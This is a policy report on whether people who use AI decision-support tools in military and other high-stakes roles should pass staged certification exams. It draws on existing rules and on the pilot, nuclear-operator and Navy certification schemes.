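# Operator certification before AI tools are used in high-stakes roles

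## What operator certification means, and what the rules now require

Operator certification is a formal finding, after an examination, that a person can use a given system in a given role. Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators need one. It is an open question whether people who use artificial intelligence (AI) in high-stakes jobs should need one too. A doctor may read a scan on which software has already marked a suspected tumour. An intelligence analyst may review targets that software has picked out of satellite images. In both cases a person makes the decision with advice from software, and her employer mostly determines how well she is prepared to do that.

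Some analysts think an AI tool should be used in military or safety-critical work only after its users have trained in stages and passed an exam. Others would deploy the tools immediately and train people on the job, because they think delay also does harm. A third group would examine the software rather than the users, because they think no operator can make up for a bad design.

Much of this dispute is about facts: whether armed forces have suffered when they rushed equipment into service before its users were ready, whether training helps people catch a machine's errors, whether a certificate still shows competence when the software keeps changing, and what harm waiting does. These questions are most pressing at present for military tools, because the United States used them heavily in its 2026 war against Iran. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have been testing people for longer.

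### A person, a unit or a system

In this report, an operator is anyone who uses an AI tool's output in their work or approves action based on it. A sergeant who checks vehicle detections on a screen is an operator, and so is a colonel who approves the strike without using the tool personally. A decision-support tool is software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

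Certification can apply to a system, an operator or a unit. System certification is a formal finding that a machine or software meets set requirements, as when an aviation authority approves a new model of airliner. Operator certification concerns the individual who will use the system, such as a pilot who will fly that model. Unit certification is a formal finding that a team can do the task together with the system, as when a ship's company passes a graded exercise before it deploys.

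Certifying each member of a team does not show that they work well together. Ten analysts may each have shown, working alone, that they can spot a mislabelled vehicle, but when they share a shift, each may assume that someone else has checked the image. Only an exercise with the whole shift would reveal this problem.

Certification means that an examiner tests a person and can fail them, whereas someone can complete a training course and learn very little from it. Most of the rules on military and high-risk AI require training but not certification.

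Staged certification divides operator certification into steps, each with a test the person must pass before getting more authority or riskier work. For a targeting tool, an analyst might begin on old data, move to live data under supervision, and only then send recommendations to a commander. Requalification is repeated testing that keeps a certificate valid over time or after a change to the system. Differences training covers only what has changed between two versions of a system, so a pilot moving to a new variant of a familiar aircraft need not start from the beginning. Fielding is the military term for putting a system into operational use. The three camps disagree about whether fielding should wait for the test.

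A certificate also has to specify which system it covers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys the kinds of software called military AI, from intelligence processing and logistics to autonomous weapons, and argues that a criticism of one kind does not always apply to another. Competence probably does not transfer freely between them either. An officer's skill with a supply-planning tool is little evidence of how she will treat a target recommendation, so a general certificate "in AI" would be of little use to her commander.

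### How people misjudge a machine's advice

The usual reason for examining operators, even though they make the decision, is that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy, uses the standard names for these two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if her tool labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher and she forwards the target, even though the image plainly shows a water tanker and she has time to look at it. She makes an error of omission if a tool that normally flags hospitals near a proposed strike shows no flag because its list of buildings is out of date, and she skips the map because no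 warning came up. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

Better software does not necessarily reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI often fails by producing plausible but false outputs, whereas an older machine might simply have broken down. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with a constantly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a tool give five hundred correct answers has little reason to check the next one.

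Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. This account simplifies what happened. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had correct data on the aircraft's climb, which the crew misreported, but that is not quite the same as correctly identifying the aircraft as civilian. The case still shows people making a mistake when the machine had better information.

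Calibrated trust means relying on a tool only as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. This is difficult because accuracy varies with conditions. A tool that reliably recognises vehicles in open desert by daylight may do badly in a town under cloud. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the desert labels with little checking and reviews the town labels by hand. She needs good judgment to do this, and she also needs to be told where testing has shown that the tool fails.

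Kahn and colleagues point out that strong automation bias rules out aversion to automation, but a person without the bias need not be averse. The two faults are therefore not simply opposite ends of one scale, and an examination would have to catch both. If every case in the test contained a machine error, a candidate could pass by distrusting everything, and she would then be useless with a tool that is usually right.

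### What a decision-support tool does in a targeting staff

A targeting staff finds things to strike, works out what to strike them with and asks a commander to decide. The Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's early flagship AI programme, is the best-known American tool for this work. It combines computer vision and other machine learning with software that pulls together data from many sources.

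*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the inputs and outputs of such tools in general terms. The inputs include sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data, orders and planning documents. Some tools also take in social media feeds and military chat. The software combines all this into a single, continually updated store of information, from which each user draws what her job requires.

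In practice, a drone might film a group of vehicles, and the vision software would mark them and propose a type. The system would combine that detection with other reports from the area. An officer who directs a corps's artillery and missiles would then see a list of likely threats in a suggested order of priority, with the units best able to engage each one. Once someone with the authority approves a strike, the software can write the message that assigns the target and send it to the unit in the right format.

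Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", while AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. His statement describes who has formal authority, but not how much the software affects the choice beforehand. A commander approves or refuses what reaches her, and a vehicle that the software ranked last, or never detected, may not reach her. Wood and colleagues raise a related worry about framing effects, in which the way a tool presents the options can undermine careful weighing of them. The software's influence is a good reason to count the approving officer as an operator, even though she may be the person with the least time for a training course.

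Maven spread quickly. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the system in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco record that the experiment "did not go especially well". By 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations, had licences. Press reports credit the system with much of the pace of American strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. An examination for Maven's operators would therefore have to cover thousands of people who already use it.

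The most quoted figure about Maven concerns staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They treat this as a benchmark for what similar tools could do elsewhere, such as in ammunition supply. The comparison covers only headcounts and gives no error rates for either staff. Better sensors and networks presumably account for part of the reduction over those nineteen years. Kahn and colleagues present the same case as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but a hundred is the ratio of the two staff sizes, and a claim about time would need its own evidence.

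Even if the true ratio is much smaller, far fewer people now look at each target. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that conventional planning has checks and balances because it involves many planners with different kinds of expertise. With AI, he says, it is almost impossible to see how the system reached its answer. If he is right, the skill of the twenty people who remain and their ability to work as a team matter more than they did for any twenty of the two thousand.

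### What existing rules require of operators

None of the main rules on military or high-risk AI requires operators to pass an exam. The rules differ in whom they bind, which tools they cover and how firmly they require training.

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's binding policy on autonomy in weapons. Its best-known requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive is more concrete about training. "Adequate training" and doctrine must be available, the department must review them periodically, and operators and commanders must use them to understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface between weapon and person must be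 "readily understandable to trained operators".

The directive requires training but does not prescribe an examination. Its original 2012 text also required the military departments to certify that operators had received training in the system's capabilities. This fell short of operator certification because it confirmed that operators had taken a course without establishing whether they could do the job afterward.

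The directive's scope is a larger problem. It covers weapons, and it doesn't count a tool that recommends targets to a human planner as a weapon. The directive therefore may not require an officer who relies on Maven to choose what to bomb to train on it. The text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the Pentagon to rewrite it. When Liang wrote for the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*, the January 2023 version was still the latest.

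The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a wider reach but is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues reproduce, states should ensure that personnel "who use or approve the use of" military AI are "trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The stated aims are to help personnel make sound judgements in context and to reduce automation bias. Because the provision applies to military AI in general, it covers decision-support tools, and it expressly includes officers who approve the use of a system.

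This provision also requires training but no examination, so it leaves unclear how a government would know that its officers understand a tool "sufficiently". One state could comply with an afternoon of slides and another with a six-month course, and both could say in good faith that they had met the requirement. The provisional text of May 2025 from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons also leaves the method open. It calls on states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. Those measures could include training, a redesigned screen or review by a second person, but the text requires none of these in particular.

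The European Union's AI Act is binding law and has the most detailed provisions on operators of any of these texts. It does not apply to armed forces' own tools, because Article 2 excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act matters here for civilian work such as power supply and policing, and as a model of how a legislature might write such duties.

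Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures towards "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a version under which the Commission and member states would only encourage such measures. Training is the obvious way to comply with the 2024 wording, but neither version requires an examination.

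Two further articles apply only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes safety components of critical infrastructure and many police uses. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 does not require training or an examination, but Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

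Article 26 requires competence separately from training. A nurse who has finished the course on a diagnostic tool but still cannot tell when it is wrong would have the training but not the competence. This requirement brings Article 26 closer to operator certification than either the American directive or the Political Declaration. However, the Act leaves the employer to judge competence and does not prescribe an examination.

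The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already come under EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the changes in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### The American defence bill for fiscal 2027

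The National Defense Authorization Act is the yearly law in which the US Congress sets policy for the Pentagon. The fiscal 2027 version could change the American rules considerably, but it was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The House of Representatives passed its bill on 22 July, though reports of the vote differ. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206, and Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill in June, but Democrats in the full Senate blocked debate on it on 14 July over the war with Iran and the level of spending.

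Committee staff nevertheless began to reconcile the two texts in September. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis of 17 November, the law firm Holland & Knight considered enactment likely but expected no vote in either chamber before December. Congress was still negotiating the final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Legal 500 does not list AI among the major disputes, which may mean that the AI provisions are safe or only that the negotiators have had larger disagreements.

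The Senate committee's text, as Liang describes it, would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. People would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI and to intervene or stop them, and the systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These requirements are much closer to system certification than to operator certification.

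The Senate text includes less about people. A new command for robotics and autonomous systems would handle joint training, among other duties. The Pentagon would also have to assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". That assessment would cover the force as a whole without testing individual operators.

The House committee went further on scope. Its bill would have the Pentagon establish or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including target development and the matching of weapons to targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports this as an extension of Directive 3000.09, and Clark calls it a "big change". The extension would bring tools like Maven under the directive. Whether the directive's training requirement would also apply to them depends on how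 the Pentagon writes the guidelines. The committee also wanted to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models, through what MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes as a "rapid deployment framework".

Both bills provide for incident reporting. The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill would create a programme to track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation. The law firm Wiley noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the original proposal protected people who make disclosures but left other details vague.

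None of these reported provisions requires an operator to pass an examination before using an AI tool. The incident records could still help anyone who wanted to write one. A fair test of automation bias needs realistic cases in which the tool was wrong but looked right, and operators' own near misses would be a good source of them.

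## How staged certification works for pilots, reactor operators and naval crews

In the United States, airline pilots, nuclear reactor operators and the sailors who stand watch on warships must pass tests before they work without supervision. Passing brings more responsibility, and most approvals lapse unless the person keeps practising and passes again. Anyone who wants to test users of AI tools would probably start from one of these schemes.

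### Airline pilots

To captain an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a licence. A type rating is an endorsement on the licence for one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. First officers at US airlines need one too.

The course begins in ground school, where the pilot learns the aircraft's systems, limits and procedures and takes a test on them. The pilot then moves to a full flight simulator, a replica cockpit on a moving base with a computer-generated view outside. An instructor can simulate an engine failure during take-off, which would be dangerous to practise in a real aircraft. Ground school and simulator training together commonly take one to two months.

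A practical test follows, usually in the simulator. The examiner is either an inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, or someone the FAA has designated. Designated examiners are often senior pilots at the candidate's airline, but they have to apply the FAA's published standards.

The new pilot then flies passengers under supervision. For a jet, federal rules generally require about 25 hours on scheduled flights with a check pilot, and 100 hours in that type of aircraft within 120 days of the test to consolidate the new skills. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), a circular on how the agency sets pilot training for new and modified aircraft, says supervised flying may also be appropriate when an airline introduces a new system or a new kind of operation, such as ocean crossings.

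A type rating never expires, but a captain must meet recurring requirements to keep using it. She normally takes a proficiency check every year, with a simulator session or another check about halfway between. A check pilot also observes her on a scheduled flight once a year. If she has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, she must requalify before she carries passengers. Airlines with an approved alternative programme use different intervals. The FAA can set separate deadlines for emergencies that are not part of every check, so that a pilot does not go years without practising one.

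### Differences training for a new variant

Manufacturers often sell several versions of one aircraft. The FAA grades the differences between two versions from A to E and sets the minimum training and the minimum check for each grade.

| Level | Typical change | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor or self-evident, such as an updated version of an engine | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None until the next regular check |
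| B | A system that works much as before but needs explaining, such as new audio equipment | A lecture or computer lesson | A test on that task or system |
| C | Part of a task, such as using a different flight management computer | Practice on a device that reproduces the system | A test on a suitable device |
| D | Whole flying tasks, such as using a new type of speedbrake | Practice on a device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | A partial proficiency check on the differences |
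| E | Differences so large that pilots need a high-fidelity setting to learn them | A full flight simulator or the aircraft | A full proficiency check |

The training and the check can have different levels, so a change might need level C training but only a level B check. Only level E can lead to a separate type rating. For example, the FAA placed the Boeing 767-400 at level D relative to the older 767-200 after comparing features such as displays and switch positions, according to a federal notice on Justia (2007).

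A panel called a Flight Standardization Board decides the level. The manufacturer proposes one, along with a training course. For anything beyond minor changes, the board compares how the two aircraft handle. Pilots chosen by the board then take the course, and the board tests whether it has prepared them. If they fail, the manufacturer has to change the aircraft, the procedures or the training before it tries again, and it generally cannot return with a lower level. Few employers test a software course before they send staff on it.

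Manufacturers have a commercial reason to propose a low level, because an airline saves money if its pilots can switch versions after reading a handout. Small changes can also add up over decades. Under the circular, boards should choose a comparison aircraft that will reveal both the accumulated changes and the largest individual ones. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that, since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the boards for airliners must also include airline pilots of varying experience.

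An aircraft's approval also depends partly on pilot training. Engineers may rate a failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic because they expect the pilot to step in. The FAA now asks manufacturers to explain such assumptions, including how quickly they expect pilots to react, so that the board can judge whether the training supports them. An AI tool's supplier makes a similar assumption when it counts on a human reviewer to catch errors.

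### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who works the controls of a US power reactor. A senior operator, who directs the others, needs a higher licence. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the rules as of July 2026.

Before an applicant for a reactor operator's job can take the examination, her employer must certify that she has completed the plant's training and that it needs her in the job. She must also pass a medical examination and have carried out at least five significant control actions that affect the nuclear reaction or the power level, at the plant or on its simulator. Most candidates train for well over a year before they reach this point.

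The written examination for reactor operators draws on 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and the examination for senior operators adds another seven. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a session that normally takes place on a simulator. Candidates must read instruments, respond to alarms and control the reactor in normal and emergency conditions. They must also show that they can work within the control-room team, so the individual test includes an element of unit certification.

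The simulator usually copies the control room of one plant. If candidates use it for their required control actions, it must also reproduce the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The owner has to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies.

Plant owners may write both parts of the examination and may run and grade the written paper, but the NRC must approve the material beforehand. Travers (1998), in *Final Rule -- Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, sought approval for this arrangement after a trial in 1995 and 1996. The NRC can still refuse an owner's offer and write the examination itself. A candidate who fails can apply again after two months, but must wait six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

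A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, covers one facility and ends if the operator leaves her employer. To keep it active, she must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. If she works fewer, she must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. She must also requalify continuously, in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination and a yearly operating test. Her employer normally runs these tests under an NRC-approved programme.

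Parts of this scheme may soon loosen. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), slides from February, lists Part 55 among the rules under revision. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor regulation that would make the licensing of control-room staff more flexible.

### What Three Mile Island changed

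The control-room crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania held NRC licences on 28 March 1979, when the plant had the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The crew throttled them back because a gauge indicated that the system was too full and their training had stressed the danger of overfilling it. About half of the reactor core melted. The accident involved both too much and too little trust in machines, because the crew believed a misleading display and overrode an automatic system that was working correctly.

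A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found the training of the operators at Three Mile Island greatly deficient. It may have been adequate for normal operation, but it paid too little attention to serious accidents, and the crew's training simulator had not been programmed to reproduce the one they faced. A similar valve had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water but closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned that crews needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

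The NRC responded by raising the pass mark for the written examination from 70 to 80 per cent and adding questions on heat transfer and fluid behaviour. It also made simulators a much larger part of testing. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out what had broken. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread lessons between them. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to write rules on simulator training and operating tests, and the present version of Part 55 dates from 1987.

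Part 55 now lists 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions for requalification. Operators practise 12 of them every year and the rest every two years, unless the NRC has approved a programme that the plant based on its own analysis of the job. The list includes stuck control rods, failed instruments and several kinds of coolant loss. It also includes coolant reaching boiling point, the condition that made the gauge at Three Mile Island misleading.

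### Navy crews

The US Navy certifies individuals first and then the ship. A sailor who wants to stand a particular watch works through a Personnel Qualification Standard, a booklet of required knowledge and tasks. Someone already qualified for that watch questions her on each item and signs it off. She also stands the watch under instruction, with a qualified person beside her.

For a demanding post such as officer of the deck, who runs the bridge on the captain's behalf, a board of officers then questions her, and the captain decides whether to qualify her. A new officer often needs most of a year to reach that stage. The qualification applies only to that ship, so she must satisfy the new captain after a transfer. Since two fatal collisions in 2017, the Navy has also assessed its officers' ship handling in simulators ashore at several points in their careers, which gives it an opinion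 from outside the ship.

Unit certification comes after a long maintenance period, when many of the crew are new. In a basic phase of roughly six months, outside trainers from an Afloat Training Group watch the crew carry out drills. The ship needs a separate certification for each area, including navigation, engineering and damage control. A damage-control drill might test whether the crew can contain a fire in an engine room while the bridge team keeps the ship under way.

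The ship then trains with the rest of its carrier strike group, finishing with a Composite Training Unit Exercise that lasts several weeks. A separate command plays the enemy and assesses the group, and senior commanders use the results to decide whether to certify the group for deployment. The Navy plans this sequence around a cycle of about three years, after which the ship has to qualify again.

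Sailors move to new posts every few years, so a ship can hold a valid certificate after much of the team that earned it has left. Ships can also sail with expired certificates, as several based in Japan did before the collisions of 2017.

### What the schemes depend on

A certificate is useful only while the equipment stays roughly as it was when the operator was tested. Airliners and reactors change slowly, and their owners usually know exactly what has changed, but a supplier can replace the model inside a targeting tool overnight. The FAA's five levels would be a sensible way to sort such updates, but they require someone to list the differences between the old and new versions. After engineers retrain an image-recognition model, they may not know which vehicles it now mislabels until they test it again.

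Realistic simulators are possible for reactors and aircraft because engineers understand the physics and can compare the simulator with the real machine. An examiner for a targeting tool could replay old drone footage through the current software, but she would have to know what was in each image, and armed forces often cannot establish that. A new enemy might also use decoys that do not appear in the old footage.

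The examiner also needs a good list of failures to test operators on. At Three Mile Island, licensed operators responded badly to a failure their training had not covered. The list for reactors came from decades of engineering analysis and from accidents. The list for an AI targeting tool would be much shorter until incident records had built up.

Examiners vary in how independent they are of the candidate's employer. The NRC must approve a plant's examination, but the plant may write it. An FAA examiner may work for the candidate's airline, and Navy captains judge their own officers. An outside check probably matters most when an employer is short of staff, because it then has the most reason to pass a weak candidate. A targeting staff in wartime would be in that position.

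Aviation's rules are not fully ready for AI either. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) concluded that the FAA generally has the legal power to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that it would have to update pilot licensing and personnel training, among other things.

### Whether certification reduced accidents

After the reforms, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American nuclear reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. No US power reactor has had a core meltdown since 1979, but such accidents were rare before then too, so their absence is weak evidence that the reforms worked.

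Better operators probably account for some of the fall in shutdowns. But the plants also improved their equipment, maintenance and procedures in the same years, and the new industry institute was inspecting them. Many automatic shutdowns begin with a faulty part, which testing operators can do little to prevent.

Certification's effect on airline accidents is even harder to isolate. Fatal crashes have become far rarer since the 1970s, but type ratings and regular checks already existed then, so their existence alone cannot explain the improvement. Better simulators and teamwork training may explain part of it. Equipment clearly explains another part, since crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply after US airlines had to install ground-proximity warnings in the mid-1970s. A proper comparison would need airlines that flew similar aircraft with unexamined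 pilots, which no regulator is likely to allow.

Naval aviation offers slightly better evidence because its reforms can be dated. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954. Around the end of the 1950s, the Navy began sending pilots to special squadrons to learn their aircraft before joining an operational unit, and in 1961 it introduced standard procedures with regular checks. The accident rate kept falling through the 1960s, but it had already dropped steeply during the 1950s, as carriers received angled flight decks that made a missed landing much less dangerous. The training reforms probably saved lives, but the figures do not separate their effect from that of safer ships and aircraft.

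## The case for certifying operators before an AI tool is used

Advocates of certification for AI operators argue mainly from the mistakes AI tools make and who is in a position to notice them, rather than from accident statistics. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write for commanders who coordinate artillery, supplies and several units at once, and think AI could help them a good deal. But they assume people will remain "the last line of defense" when the software falls short, so all five of their recommendations concern people and organisations.

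### What an operator has to know

Probasco and colleagues group the tools' limits under scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope means the situations and uses a tool suits. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly on images of a Russian or German town, where the landscape looks different, and its user may not notice. Scope also depends on who reads the output. A trained intelligence officer might safely use a language model that summarises reports, but a senior commander may lack the background to spot what the summary has left out or made up.

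AI tools cannot answer some questions reliably, however much data they have, and an operator who does not know this may trust all of their predictions equally. For example, software can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys well-understood physical laws, but it cannot predict an enemy's next move with the same confidence.

The data may also be thin or lopsided. Armies hide their most valuable equipment, so a model has few pictures of it to learn from. One sensor may flood the system with reports about a single area while a unit with poor communications hardly appears. An operator needs to know that an empty area on the resulting map may mean missing reports.

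Some problems arise in human-machine interaction, when a person reads the tool's output. Language models can produce false justifications for their recommendations, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Employers can make this worse by assuming that a fast tool needs fewer staff.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that software mostly cannot yet warn users when it is likely to be wrong, and that image classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong labels. Advocates conclude that the operator's own knowledge matters and should be tested. A supplier could instead put some of that knowledge on the screen, for example in a banner saying the tool is untested in towns, but a banner helps only with weaknesses that someone has already found.

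### Examinations, unit checks and safety officers

Probasco and colleagues propose that operators first study a tool and experiment with it where mistakes do no harm, then move quickly to practical experience. A unit commander, who would have the same conflict of interest as a Navy captain, would grant each operator a level of qualification that matches their role. Probasco and colleagues describe the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader because it has a programme for qualifying and certifying AI users.

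They are less clear about how strongly they recommend exams. According to the summary CSET published, people involved in lethal operations "should undergo examinations", but according to the body of the paper, tools for lethal decisions "could also be paired with" exams. The authors set no pass mark and do not state outright that operators must pass before a tool is used.

They are firmer about units, and want leaders to certify that the organisation can carry out a commander's intent with the tool, even where the operators are good. They want this assessed frequently or continuously because conditions keep changing. Units would log how they used the tool, and data scientists and test specialists would use the logs to judge both the software and the unit.

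Some evidence supports testing the whole team. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA experiments with electronic checklists that gave flight crews automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked to each other less before deciding.

Each unit would also have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the safety officers many units already have. The officer would teach colleagues about the tools and report incidents to a central repository, and the military would publish some of the reports.

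Operator certification would cover the decision-support tools that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* that these tools can bring errors, bias and a risk of escalation into lethal decisions.

Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026) describes an April plan that requires people in AI jobs to prove their skills, where previously they only had to complete a course. The plan does not introduce testing for operators. Other personnel would get training in basic AI literacy.

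In August 2026 the research institute RAND proposed broader, "stackable" certificates for Air Force and Space Force officers. Military Times reports that they would cover AI, data literacy and cyber operations, and that an officer would collect them over her career. RAND acknowledges a lack of assessments of such certificates in military or government organisations, and recommends pilot programmes before wide adoption. Like any general certificate in AI, these would be weak evidence that an officer can catch the errors of the specific tool she uses.

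### Operators as handlers

Classroom teaching may not give operators a feel for a particular model. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that future operators of a military AI system take part while engineers train it, as handlers do throughout a combat dog's training. They would get to know the training data, watch the model make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After a deployment, they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

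Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. A dog's owner can often tell that something is wrong with the dog without being able to explain its behaviour. In combat there may be no time to study an explanation, so an operator may have to rely on a gut feeling. Wood wants that feeling to come from long experience with the system. The handler would also be responsible for the results and would have to halt a strike if using the system seemed too dangerous.

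Wood accepts that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has limits. A dog's mistake is usually confined to one time and place, but a flaw in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

The number of users is probably a bigger difficulty. A combat dog works with one handler at a time, but Maven has thousands of users, who could not all sit with the engineers. A few operators from each command might do so and then teach the others.

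An operator can also wrongly believe that she knows a model. Wood's proposal, which he calls a sketch, does not include an examination, but one would be easy to add. An examiner could show the operator new images and ask her to predict which ones the model will mislabel. Armies already test military dogs and their handlers as pairs.

### The argument from military history

Hay begins his essay with the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the British tanks on the Somme in 1916, most of which broke down, got stuck in the mud or attacked without a sound plan. He concludes that soldiers must understand a new technology's faults before they depend on it, and that leaders must know what to do when it fails. The tank example only partly supports this, because training could not have made the tanks mechanically reliable, and armies learned to use them well through years of trying them in battle.

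Secret codes may be a closer parallel, because a good code can fail through careless use. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes how the Japanese navy repeatedly used one codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers identify the island as the target of the 1942 attack. In 1943 the Japanese transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's itinerary in code, and the Americans decoded it and shot down his aircraft. Müller and colleagues think better-trained users would have varied their codewords and transmitted less. That seems right, but the Americans could already read parts of the code, so training alone would not have kept it secure.

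### A staged scheme for a targeting tool

None of these papers describes an actual test, so the scheme below is an illustration with invented pass marks. It is for an analyst whose tool finds vehicles in drone video and nominates some of them as targets. To move to the next stage, she must catch the tool's errors and accept enough of its correct advice.

| Stage | What the analyst may do | Wrong advice: pass mark | Right advice: pass mark |
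|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Study the tool and its known failures | Catch 9 of 10 errors | Accept 8 of 10 |
| Recorded data | Review old footage | Catch all 59 errors | Reject at most 40 of 1,121 |
| Supervised use | Work in an exercise while a qualified analyst checks every decision | Catch all 20 errors | Reject at most 19 of 380 |
| Limited authority | Forward targets alone where the tool has tested well | Catch all 59 errors, drawn from harder conditions | Reject at most 40 of 1,121 |
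| Full authority | Forward targets in all conditions her job covers | Repeat the recorded-data test each year | Repeat the recorded-data test each year |

For the recorded-data test, examiners choose footage in which they know what each vehicle was. They add seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations inserted on purpose. Some should be omissions, such as a rocket launcher that the software fails to mark.

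Operators use the tool under supervision in a military exercise. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes exercises as settings where operators and developers can try out decision-support tools in realistic but controlled conditions. Examiners could also limit the operators' sleep or cut their communications.

With limited authority, the analyst might forward sightings of vehicles in open desert by daylight, while a colleague checks anything in a town. The errors in her last test would come from towns, bad weather and decoys. A commander approves every strike and would need a version of the test for his own role.

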